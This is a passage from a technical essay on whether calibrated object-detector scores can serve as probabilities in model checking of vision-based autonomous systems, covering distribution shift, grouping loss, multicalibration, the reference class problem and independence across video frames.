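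Statistical guarantees have the same limit. Conformal risk control uses labelled data to choose a detector's threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a budget. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) explains that under arbitrary shift, this method's bound loosens in proportion to the total-variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event in the two populations. For clear and foggy images, this distance is close to its maximum of 1 because almost anyone can tell them apart, and the bound then does not rule out the detector missing every object.

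Labels from several known conditions offer some protection. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) describes how a map fitted to pooled data can be wrong in every condition, and proposes fitting the isotonic map to minimise the largest squared error across conditions instead of the average. With equal amounts of clear and foggy data, the pooled map turns the score of 0.9 into 0.76, which is wrong for both. The worst-case fit gives 0.62, because fog has the larger squared error at every value above 0.5, and that error is smallest at 0.62. This value is right for fog but too low for clear weather, and the method offers no guarantee for snow.

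### How large the errors are

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison of methods on image classifiers. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to two standard image collections. With every method, calibration and accuracy got worse as the distortions got stronger. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low only for weak distortions. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best for strong ones, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On ad-click data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no recalibration.

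The advantage of averaging has not carried over easily to object detectors, whose boxes must first be matched across models. In *Query2Uncertainty*, six camera-based detectors combined had a calibration error of 9.1 percentage points on familiar data, compared with 8.6 for a single detector. The matching step tended to merge the boxes of neighbouring objects.

Kuzucu and colleagues fitted recalibration maps for Deformable DETR on familiar images and tested them on changed ones. The errors below, in percentage points, measure the difference between the score and the overlap of the detected and true boxes. They therefore indicate how well a map transfers but do not directly measure the probability that an object is present.

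| Test images | Raw | After Platt | After isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, familiar | 20.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Cityscapes with other distortions | 21.4 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| COCO, familiar | 12.7 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| COCO with distortions | 14.6 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Obj45K, a different photo collection | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.2 |

Isotonic regression removed almost half the calibration error in fog but less than a quarter under the other distortions, and on Obj45K it slightly increased the error. The fog is a mild test because it is artificial and covers the same streets with the same labels. It still made detection much worse, raising a combined measure of misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes from 57 to 69, but the recalibrated scores remained fairly accurate.

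In another test, Kuzucu and colleagues fitted an isotonic map on the photo collection Objects365 and applied it to detections on COCO. The error was 14.2 points, compared with 12.8 without recalibration and 1.3 with a map fitted on COCO. Yang and colleagues similarly fit a map on ImageNet photographs and apply it to videos, although with a different detector. Kuzucu and colleagues also got good results for the open-vocabulary detectors GLIP and Grounding DINO, but only tested them on familiar images. A new query is also a shift for such detectors, even if the camera and the weather stay the same.

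Changing the training does not reliably solve the problem. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) presents a training loss that lowered calibration error on both familiar and shifted data in the paper's own tests. But on the foggy streets, Kuzucu and colleagues measured a calibration error of 24.7 points for a detector trained with this loss, compared with 18.5 for the ordinary detector.

The tests in *Query2Uncertainty* cover a camera-based and a laser-based 3D detector on nuScenes, with ten kinds of corruption at three strengths. Here an error is a gap between the score and the share of correct detections, averaged over classes and score cut-offs:

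| Detector and data | Raw | One isotonic map | Isotonic map per class | Density-aware map per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, familiar | 8.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Laser, familiar | 15.5 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Laser, corrupted | 22.5 | 15.7 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The density-aware map, the paper's own proposal, uses both the score and a measure of how closely the detector's internal description of an object resembles those of objects it detected correctly during training. This lets it adjust the scores of unfamiliar objects without new labels. Adding this measure helped only slightly under corruption, where fitting a separate map for each class helped far more. The measure helped more when the detector moved from Boston to Singapore, reducing the error of the per-class isotonic map from 5.1 to 3.6 points. The method relies on the detector making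 more mistakes on unfamiliar objects, so it cannot correct a change in the base rate among objects that look familiar.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a set of real scenes in bad weather and at night. Three of them had these expected calibration errors, in percentage points:

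| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

YOLO11m's calibration seems unaffected, but the detector found only 36 per cent of people at night, compared with 55 per cent in clear daylight. When it reported a person, it was right about as often at night as in daylight (74 per cent, against 75). The scores of reported boxes can therefore stay calibrated while the miss rate rises from 45 to 64 per cent, and a closed-loop model needs the miss rate. Many boxes with scores near zero could also keep the average error this low.

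The DETR figures probably reflect training more than weather, since this detector was already inaccurate and badly calibrated on clear days. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of weather, because the two datasets differ in location and camera.

Taylor and colleagues left a YOLOv8x detector unchanged and looked for score thresholds that would keep the share of missed objects below 20 per cent. With one threshold for all bad-weather images, the detector missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. With a threshold chosen on clear days, it missed between 28 and 36 per cent at night. Separate thresholds for each condition met the target, but at night they produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Using separate thresholds also requires the system to identify the current condition, and the weather estimators they tried could not reliably detect fog from the camera image.

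In most of these tests, calibration error grew as the change in conditions became stronger, and detectors usually became overconfident because their accuracy fell faster than their scores. But the raw error was lower in artificial fog than on clear streets, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under shift, notes that scores can also become too low and that the error can vary by class, object size and image region. A modeller who knows only that conditions have changed therefore cannot correct the scores by lowering them all by a fixed amount.

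### A separate perception model for each condition

If the conditions are known in advance, a modeller can use a separate set of probabilities for each. Averaging across conditions is risky even when the average is right. The detector described earlier has an error rate of 10 per cent in clear weather and 38 per cent in fog. If one day in ten is foggy, its average error rate is 12.8 per cent, and a model that uses this average would put the probability of three errors in a row at 0.128³ = 0.0021. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.0064, three times as high, because the errors are concentrated on foggy days.

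Watson and colleagues, who found very different risks for bright and dark images of a taxiway, build a separate confusion matrix and Markov chain for each condition. They define a scenario as one condition lasting a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark.

The method calculates each scenario once and summarises it in two parts. The matrix A contains the probabilities of ending in each safe state, and the vector b contains the probability of failure from each starting state. With P for the transition matrix in condition e and H for the number of steps,

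$$P_e^{H} = \begin{bmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The bottom row means that a failed system stays failed. If a second scenario follows the first, the combined failure probabilities are b₁ + A₁b₂. That is the probability of failing in the first scenario plus the probability of surviving it and failing in the second.

An example from the paper has two safe states. A system that starts the scenario in the first state ends it in the first state with probability 0.6, in the second with probability 0.2, and in failure with probability 0.2. A system that starts in the second state fails with probability 0.1. The probability of failure over two runs of the scenario, starting in the first state, is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

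For the taxiing plane, the order of the conditions also affects the failure probability. If the plane very probably starts centred and straight, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.323 when light is followed by darkness and 0.368 when darkness is followed by light. A single model built from mixed images cannot represent this difference.

When nobody knows the order in advance, a further rule gives an upper bound. It requires a condition φ on where the system is likely to be at the start of a scenario. Suppose that from any start satisfying φ, every scenario fails with probability at most ε, and that φ holds again at the end if the system has survived. Each scenario then has a survival probability of at least 1 − ε, so after k scenarios in any order

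$$P(\text{failure}) \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For bright light alone, Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 0.01, so the probability of at least one failure in ten consecutive scenarios is at most 0.096. For any sequence of light and darkness, they used ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 0.84 after five scenarios. The rule is therefore valid for an unpredictable environment, but the bound is informative only if every condition is fairly safe.

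The guarantee depends on the list of conditions and on the counts. Even the small taxiing model has 15 states, so two lighting conditions need 30 sets of labelled images, and splitting each by rain or no rain would double that. The method treats the observed shares as exact probabilities, with no allowance for small samples. Results for bright and dark conditions don't automatically cover dusk. Watson and colleagues leave such gradual changes to future work.

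### Testing an old model against new data

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, start from a different situation. An engineer has already verified a system in one environment and wants to know whether the result still applies in another. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect labelled data in the old environment and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each report in each state. These intervals define an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition probability may lie anywhere in its interval.
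2. Use a model checker to find the lowest satisfaction probability that any choice within the intervals allows. Call this 1 − β.
3. Collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the new report probabilities lie inside the old intervals. Call this 1 − γ.

The result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system meets its requirement in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

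The third step uses Bayes' rule. Before seeing new data, the method treats all possible report probabilities in a state as equally likely, and the new counts then update this belief. Take a state in which the detector was right on 90 of 100 old images, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.824 to 0.951. The new data can then lead to very different values:

| Correct in the new environment | Probability that the new rate lies in the old interval |
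|---|---|
| 88 of 100 | about 0.92 |
| 9 of 10 | about 0.50 |
| 62 of 100 | practically 0 |

The second row has the same share of correct answers as the old data, but too few images to be conclusive. Wider intervals in the first step would raise all these probabilities, but they would also lower the guaranteed 1 − β, since the model checker could then use worse values.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a target using noisy estimates of its position. They divided the space into 576 squares and collected 200 estimates in each. The model they used for the comparison with new environments gave a lower bound of 0.58 on the probability of success. In four further datasets from the old environment, the agent always succeeded and 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten new environments with a constant error added to the estimates, 1 − γ was always 0.

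The same experiment shows that a moderate increase in perception error can make a closed-loop system fail abruptly. A run succeeded if the agent came within 2 units of the target. The agent succeeded in 51 per cent of runs with an added error of 2.45 units, but in only 2.5 per cent with an added error of 3 units.

The perfect separation of old and new environments is less impressive than it looks, because Peper and colleagues left out the smaller shifts, which they could not clearly assign to either group. An engineer would need the most help with these cases.

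The theorem requires the whole new system to fit inside the old model, but the experiments report 1 − γ as a median over states. Even with a median of 0.75, there can be states in which the new environment almost certainly falls outside the intervals, and the vehicle may spend most of its time in those states. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with few data would otherwise dominate the result. The theorem's requirement is very hard to meet. With separate beliefs for 576 states, a probability of 0.99 in each gives only a 0.3 per cent chance that all of them fit. A poor fit removes the guarantee but does not prove that the system is unsafe, since the differences may be harmless or even favourable.

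The method needs new labels that give the true state behind every new estimate. If the engineer has enough labels for a high 1 − γ in every state, those labels may also be enough to build a new model for the new environment directly.

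## Is a calibrated score the probability for this particular scene?

A calibrated detector's scores are correct on average. About 90 per cent of the images it scores at 0.9 show a pedestrian, but that share may differ considerably for particular kinds of image. A model checker that analyses one video needs the probability for that video, so a calibrated score can be the wrong input even without distribution shift.

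The extreme case is the program that ignores the image and always returns the base rate. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in lending. If a bank gives every member of a community the community's average probability of repaying a loan, its predictions are perfectly calibrated for that community but far too low for members who are almost certain to repay.

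### A score that is wrong by day and by night

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 images a score of 0.90 for "a pedestrian is present":

| | Images | Pedestrian present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 760 | 0.95 |
| Night | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |

The score's calibration error is zero, yet the score is 5 percentage points too low by day and 20 points too high at night. At night, the proposition is false in 30 per cent of the images, compared with the 10 per cent that the score implies. A recalibration map can't correct this, since all 1,000 images have the same score.

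How much this matters depends on the question. An archivist can add up the scores to find how many of the 1,000 images show a pedestrian, and will get the right answer, 900. But if an engineer wants to know whether one particular night image shows a pedestrian, its score is much too high.

### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to measure this kind of error in neural networks. They distinguish three quantities. S is the score, Q is the true probability given the whole image, and C is the average of Q over all images with the same score. A calibrated network has S = C, but Q can still vary from image to image. With Y equal to 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

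$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

The grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among images with the same score. The irreducible loss is the error that would remain if the network returned Q for every image. Other proper scoring rules, such as the negative log-likelihood, split in the same way, with a different measure of distance.

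In the day-and-night example, suppose that only light affects the true probability. The calibration loss is then 0, the grouping loss is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010, and the irreducible loss is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.080. The three losses add up to 0.090, the squared error of a calibrated score of 0.90.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that a recalibration map leaves the grouping loss unchanged if it gives different scores different values. If it merges scores that had different frequencies, the grouping loss increases. The cut-offs in Yang and colleagues' video automaton merge scores this way, since every score of 0.64 or more becomes 1.

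We cannot observe Q for a single image, but we can measure its average over a group of similar images. Suppose images with a score of 0.7 fall into two equally large regions, with 60 per cent of answers correct in one and 80 per cent in the other. The grouping loss at that score is then at least 0.01, and it is higher if the true probability also varies within either region.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers. They sorted the answers into 15 bins by score and used half the data to divide each bin into regions, based on the network's internal features. They then counted correct answers in each region on the other half, and corrected the result for chance differences and for the width of the bins. The networks had trained on ImageNet photographs, and the main test used ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds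 of object. Some of the results were:

| Network on ImageNet-R | Calibration loss, raw | Calibration loss, after isotonic | Grouping loss (at least), raw | Grouping loss (at least), after isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT L-16 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Inception | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
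| AlexNet | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Isotonic regression removed the calibration loss but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. The square root of the grouping loss is the typical difference between a calibrated score and the true probability. For the recalibrated ConvNeXt Large, that difference is at least 24 percentage points, even though a reliability diagram would show nearly perfect calibration.

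On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the measured grouping loss never exceeded 0.003. Heavy artificial snow raised it to as much as 0.031, while a mixture of 19 distortions raised it only to 0.016. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that the distortions' effects partly cancel out when mixed. These results fit the evidence that scores are more reliable on familiar data. They also add a reason for caution when the data shifts, because fitting a new calibration map to the shifted data would not remove the grouping loss.

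The measurements are for classifiers that name the main object in a picture, so they don't show how large a pedestrian detector's grouping loss is. A low figure is also weak reassurance, because even 0.003 corresponds to a typical difference of 5 percentage points, and *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that the grouping loss is difficult to bound from above.

### Multicalibration

The obvious remedy is to require calibration within each group that matters. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this multicalibration. The engineer first lists the groups, which may overlap, such as night images, wet roads and distant pedestrians. A predictor is multicalibrated up to an error α if, within every group on the list, the outputs with any given score v have a true frequency within α of v. (The formal definition ignores a small fraction of each group, for scores that hardly ever occur.)

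Their algorithm starts from any predictor. It repeatedly finds a group and a score at which the predictions are off by more than α, and shifts those predictions to the observed frequency. In the example, changing the score from 0.90 to 0.70 for the night images lowers the squared error by 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.008. Changing it to 0.95 for the day images lowers the error by another 0.002, which removes the rest of the 0.010 grouping loss. Every correction reduces the squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

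*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proposes a similar correction that needs no list of groups. It takes the regions that Perez-Lebel and colleagues' method finds and, within each region, replaces each score with the observed frequency for that score. The paper proves that this gives a calibrated classifier with a lower grouping loss than the original.

Multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration. With |G| groups, of which the smallest contains a share γ of all cases, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of labelled examples proportional to

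$$\frac{\log |G|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

Adding groups requires little extra data because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Making the smallest group half as large multiplies the data needed by 2.8, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 45. Computing time can also be a problem because the algorithm may have to check every group on the list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can avoid this in general.

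*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the best possible method for multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the list of groups may grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε², so reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data for multicalibration but 100 times as much for ordinary calibration. Ordinary calibration needs less data because a program can achieve it by always returning an estimate of the base rate. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration is also strictly harder than ordinary calibration when predictions are made one after another, with outcomes arriving in between.

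With a fixed list of groups, 1/ε² is still enough, but each added group can double the number of separate frequencies to estimate. Three yes-or-no conditions divide the images into 8 cells, and ten divide them into 1,024.

The error measure in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* also weights each group by its size. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the images and has scores off by 30 percentage points adds only 0.003 to the error. A modeller who cares about rare but dangerous situations therefore has to check the error within each group as well.

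### Calibration within each model state

For model checking, the relevant groups are the states of the model. If a modeller uses a score v as the probability of a transition out of state s, the score has to be right among the cases in which the system really is in s:

$$P(\text{proposition true} \mid \text{score} = v,\ \text{state} = s) = v$$

Overall calibration guarantees that a score matches the probability of a correct detection only on average over the model's states. Suppose the states record whether it is day or night, and the model uses 0.90 for both, but the true probability at night is 0.70. The model then gives a probability of 0.10 that the next detection at night is wrong, when the correct answer is 0.30.

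The condition affects video automata even when the video has constant light, because their states record which propositions were true in the previous frame. Take images with a calibrated score of 0.50. Half of them follow a frame with a pedestrian, and a pedestrian is present in 90 per cent of these. The other half follow a frame without one, and the figure is 10 per cent. The correct transition probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, but the automaton uses 0.50 from both states. (How such errors build up over a whole run is a separate matter.)

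States do not overlap, so the modeller can estimate a frequency for each one separately. Estimating a frequency near 0.9 to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 380 labelled images. The 15 states of the small taxiing model would need about 5,800 images in total, and the 576 squares in Peper and colleagues' experiment about 220,000. These totals cover a single score, and ten bins of scores would need ten times as many. A confusion matrix needs fewer images because it leaves out the score and requires only an estimate of how often each report occurs in each state.

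A modeller can reduce the work by using fewer states, but each state then covers a more varied mix of scenes. If one state covers both day and night, 0.90 is the correct average probability but is wrong for either day or night alone.

### Which group does a scene belong to?

Images can also be split by rain, distance and clothing, not just light. A clear photograph shows whether a pedestrian is present, so the true probability given the whole image is 0 or 1. A score of 0.90 is therefore off by 0.10 if there is a pedestrian and by 0.90 if there isn't. For a calibrated score, the grouping loss is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which is the entire mean squared error. If the probability for a scene means the probability given everything in the image, a score strictly between 0 and 1 can be right only when the image is ambiguous.

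A probability based on only some of an image's features depends on which features those are. Suppose a detector's reports are right in 70 per cent of night images and in 93 per cent of images of lit streets, and the test set contains no lit streets at night. For a report from a lit street at night, the data support both figures and favour neither. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. According to Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too*, it arises when a proposition can be classified in various ways and its probability changes with the classification.

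Medicine has the same difficulty. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews evidence that equally valid methods can give the same patient very different risks because they use different risk factors. Detectors can differ in the same way. If one detector gives all 1,000 images in the example a score of 0.90, and another gives 0.95 by day and 0.70 at night, both are perfectly calibrated, but they put the same image into different reference classes. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains that training a network normally sets the reference class by default, since the class consists of all inputs that receive the same prediction.

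Whether this is a problem for the idea of a scene's probability depends on what probability means. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in a group with some property, or the limit of that share in an endless series of trials, so a single scene has a probability only as a member of some group. On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability is how strongly a person with certain information expects something, as shown by the odds at which they would bet. A single scene can then have a probability, but it depends on the person and their information as well as on the scene.

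The second reading does not require a group, but we still have to choose what to take into account. Hájek argues that every major interpretation of probability, including the subjective one, has its own version of the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point against a proposal to treat medical probabilities as degrees of belief when a doctor applies them to one patient. The doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should inform the belief.

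### When a frequency can guide a single judgement

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) sets out when someone may use a group's frequency as the probability for one of its members. The members must be exchangeable, which means that the person has no reason to distinguish between them, so reordering them would not change the person's beliefs. This is weaker than assuming that the members are alike. A teacher who knows that students differ in ability, but knows nothing about them individually, can still sensibly use the overall failure rate as each student's probability of failing. Once the teacher learns that Karl is particularly bright, the overall rate no longer applies to him.

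An engineer who knows only that a calibrated detector scored an image 0.90 can reasonably use 0.90 as the probability for that image, but not if they also know that the image comes from a night drive and that the detector does worse at night. Similarly, a modeller can't use the score as the probability if the model's states contain information that the score does not reflect.

Dawid also asks which tests a set of individual forecasts should pass. Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and stays dry on every even-numbered day, and a forecaster always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain. These forecasts pass the ordinary calibration test because it rains on half of the days, but they fail when only the odd days are tested. The strictest test allows any selection of days that relies only on the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain. If two forecasters use the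 same information and both pass all tests of this kind, their forecasts must become practically identical in the long run.

This comes close to giving individual cases a unique probability, but Dawid lists serious limits. The result holds only in the long run, so changing the forecasts for any finite number of days would not affect it. No general method can guarantee forecasts that pass all the tests. The probabilities also depend on the information used, and better information leads to different probabilities, which can all be 0 or 1 if it determines every outcome. Multicalibration is a practical counterpart of the strictest test that uses a fixed list of groups and limited data.

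Dawid concludes that forecasts should not be judged by how close they come to "objective" individual risks, because "there are no such things". The practical advice is to choose deliberately which information to base forecasts on. Detailed information allows sharper forecasts, but forecasts based on a few simple characteristics are easier to check against outcomes. A modeller faces the same choice when deciding how many states a model should have.

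### Uncertainty about a fixed fact

In a recorded video, a pedestrian was either there or not. A Markov chain that described the recording's content would therefore have only transition probabilities of 0 and 1, and the video would satisfy a formula with probability 0 or 1. Transition probabilities between 0 and 1 in a video automaton express uncertainty about what was in the scene. They don't describe a system that could really move to one state or another, which is how people often read a Markov chain.

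Such statements are common outside engineering. Dawid quotes President Obama, who said after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden that it had been "a 55/45 situation" because nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. The 55 per cent is most naturally a degree of belief based on the intelligence available before the raid, since bin Laden's presence in the house was not a matter of chance.

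The probabilities in a Markov chain don't have to describe physical chance, so a defender of video automata can correctly reply that the model checker's arithmetic works equally well for degrees of belief. That arithmetic relies only on the mathematical rules of probability, which, as Dawid notes, all the main schools largely accept.

The belief reading changes what the output means. In the two-frame example with the pedestrian and the cyclist, the satisfaction probability of 0.55 means that anyone who accepts all the transition probabilities in the automaton, and the way it combines them, should be 55 per cent confident that the two appear together. If the modeller has no good reason to accept them, that conclusion has no support either, however precisely the checker computes it.

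The belief reading still requires calibration. Dawid shows that a person whose forecasts all come from one consistent set of beliefs must be certain that the forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, so miscalibration over the long run discredits those beliefs. The same test applies to satisfaction probabilities: among many videos with a result of 0.55, about 55 per cent should satisfy the formula.

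For some purposes, such as deciding which videos in an archive to watch, a reasonable degree of belief is enough. A regulator who wants to know how many journeys in a million will end in a collision needs a frequency, and a degree of belief can serve as one only if its match with observed frequencies has been tested at that level. Interpreting the score as a frequency is also more natural in a closed-loop model, because the same state recurs on many journeys with different images. Even if the network always responds to a given image in the same way, the mix of images gives each report a frequency in that state.

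### Labels as a stand-in for the truth

Every calibration measurement compares scores with annotators' labels, but the atomic proposition is about what is actually on the street. Missing labels, which occur in COCO and KITTI, can make a calibrated score look overconfident, but they can also hide a real danger when the score is low.

Suppose 2 per cent of images with a score of 0.02 have a pedestrian label. If the annotators missed half of the pedestrians in these images and made no other errors, the true frequency is 0.04, so the risk of overlooking someone is twice what the score implies. Such missed labels are plausible at low scores, because a pedestrian who is hard for the detector to find in a dark image may be hard for a person to see too. When both miss the same pedestrian, the low score is counted as correct, and recalibrating on those labels cannot reveal the error.

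The meaning of "true probability" also depends on the labels. In its discussion of calibration, *Experts Don't Cheat* uses the labels that different human annotators might give the same input as an example of what a model predicts. If seven out of ten annotators would mark a dim shape as a pedestrian, the ideal score for that image is 0.7. That score describes disagreement among annotators about a shape that either is or isn't a pedestrian.

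Repeated labels do make the probability for a single input easier to estimate, a special case that Perez-Lebel and colleagues mention. If two annotators label each image independently, the share of images that both mark as showing a pedestrian is the average of Q², and subtracting C² gives the grouping loss. Suppose that in the day-and-night example, 95 per cent of annotators would mark a pedestrian in each day image and 70 per cent in each night image. Both annotators then mark one in 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.70² = 82 per cent of the images. Subtracting 0.90² = 0.81 gives 0.01, the same grouping loss as before, without anyone needing to know that light was the cause. But the result still concerns the annotators' answers. Finding out how often a pedestrian was really there requires evidence that doesn't come from looking at the same image, such as a staged scene in which the positions of all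 pedestrians are known.

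## Can scores be multiplied across frames and propositions?

Even if every score in a video automaton is the right probability for its own frame and proposition, the satisfaction probability can still be wrong. "The crossing is always clear" is a statement about all the frames together, and thirty separate frame probabilities do not determine the probability that the crossing is clear in all thirty frames.

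For a recorded video with images I, the chain rule gives the exact probability that the propositions take the values x₁ to xₙ in successive frames:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, I)$$

A video automaton replaces each factor with P(xₜ | Iₜ), which depends only on image t, and then splits that into a separate factor for each proposition. The replacement assumes that, given image t, the earlier states and the other images add no information about xₜ. The split assumes that the propositions are independent given the image. Neither assumption causes errors where the scores are correctly 0 or 1, so the errors come from frames where the scores are uncertain.

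The choice between assuming independence and modeling dependence predates video automata. *Probabilistic Complex Event Recognition* (2017), a survey of programs that look for events in uncertain data streams, lists some that multiply probabilities as if all events were independent and others that treat each event as dependent on the one before.

### Propositions in the same frame

If two propositions have probabilities p and q, the probability that both are true can lie anywhere in the range

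$$\max(0,\,p+q-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p,q)$$

In the running example of Sharan and colleagues, "cyclist turns" scores 0.8 and "cyclist avoids obstacle" scores 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives a probability of 0.72 that both are true. If the scores are correct probabilities, the true value could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80, depending on how the two propositions are related. It is probably near 0.80, since the cyclist turns in order to avoid the obstacle, but the product is off by at most 0.08. With two scores of 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

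Yang and colleagues checked the rule "if there is a bicycle, there is a human" on driving images. Suppose a dim shape in the distance is either a cyclist or a bush, and both "bicycle" and "human" score 0.5. The automaton gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to a bicycle without a human, which would break the rule. But both propositions are true if the shape is a cyclist and false if it is a bush, so the probability of a violation is close to zero.

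*SoK* (2026), a review of how intrusion-detection programs reason about time, works through a similar case. Two signs of an attack rely on the same piece of evidence, which is sound with probability 0.9. One sign also needs a fact with probability 0.7, and the other needs a fact with probability 0.6. The confidences for the two signs are therefore 0.63 and 0.54. Their product is 0.34, but the probability of both signs is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378, because the product counts the shared evidence twice.

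A vision-language model can avoid this problem by evaluating "a bicycle without a rider" as a single proposition, but this is practical only for a few important combinations.

### The same scene at a higher frame rate

A camera films an empty crossing for 30 seconds, and "clear" gets a score of 0.99 in every frame. The computed probability that the crossing is always clear depends heavily on how many frames the modeller takes:

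| Frames per second | Frames | Product of the scores | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.99 |

The last two columns hold without any assumption about independence. With pₜ for the probability in frame t,

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_t (1-p_t)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{true in every frame}) \;\le\; \min_t p_t$$

The lower bound applies if the crossing is never blocked in two frames of the same run, so the 30 doubts of 0.01 add up to 0.30. The upper bound applies if all the doubts coincide, for instance because a shadow at the kerb is a pedestrian either in every frame or in none. For nearly identical pictures of one crossing, the true probability should be much closer to the upper bound.

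Some decrease is correct, because a crossing that is clear at 30 moments could be blocked between them. A Markov chain with memory shows how large the decrease should be. Suppose the crossing is clear at the start with probability 0.99, and a clear crossing becomes blocked with probability 0.002 in any second, or 0.0002 in any tenth of a second. The probability that it stays clear is 0.99 × 0.998²⁹ = 0.93 with 30 frames and 0.99 × 0.9998²⁹⁹ = 0.93 with 300.

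"Eventually" formulas err in the opposite direction. If "pedestrian" scores 0.01 in every frame of the same film, the automaton gives a probability of 0.26 that a pedestrian eventually appears in 30 frames, and 0.95 in 300. A search with a threshold of 0.5 would return this film of an empty crossing only at the higher frame rate.

### A condition that lasts for the whole run

Errors in different frames can also share a cause that the model leaves out. In the day-and-night example, a score of 0.90 is right on average, but the true probability is 0.95 by day and 0.70 at night. Suppose a run lasts ten frames, every frame gets this score, and 80 per cent of runs take place by day. The light stays the same within a run, and the frames are otherwise independent. The pooled score gives a probability of 0.90¹⁰ = 0.35 that a pedestrian is present in all ten frames. The true average is

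$$0.8 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.70^{10} = 0.479 + 0.006 \approx 0.48$$

Neither figure is any use for a particular run, since the probability is 0.60 by day and 0.03 at night.

Pooling, as in the fog example, also makes long runs of errors look too rare. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracker drops a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections. Five more misses lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in 5 per cent of frames by day and 30 per cent at night, or 10 per cent overall. With the pooled rate, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. With separate rates it is about 0.2 × 0.3¹⁴, or one in 100 million, nearly a million times higher. Even the second calculation assumes that misses within one night are independent.

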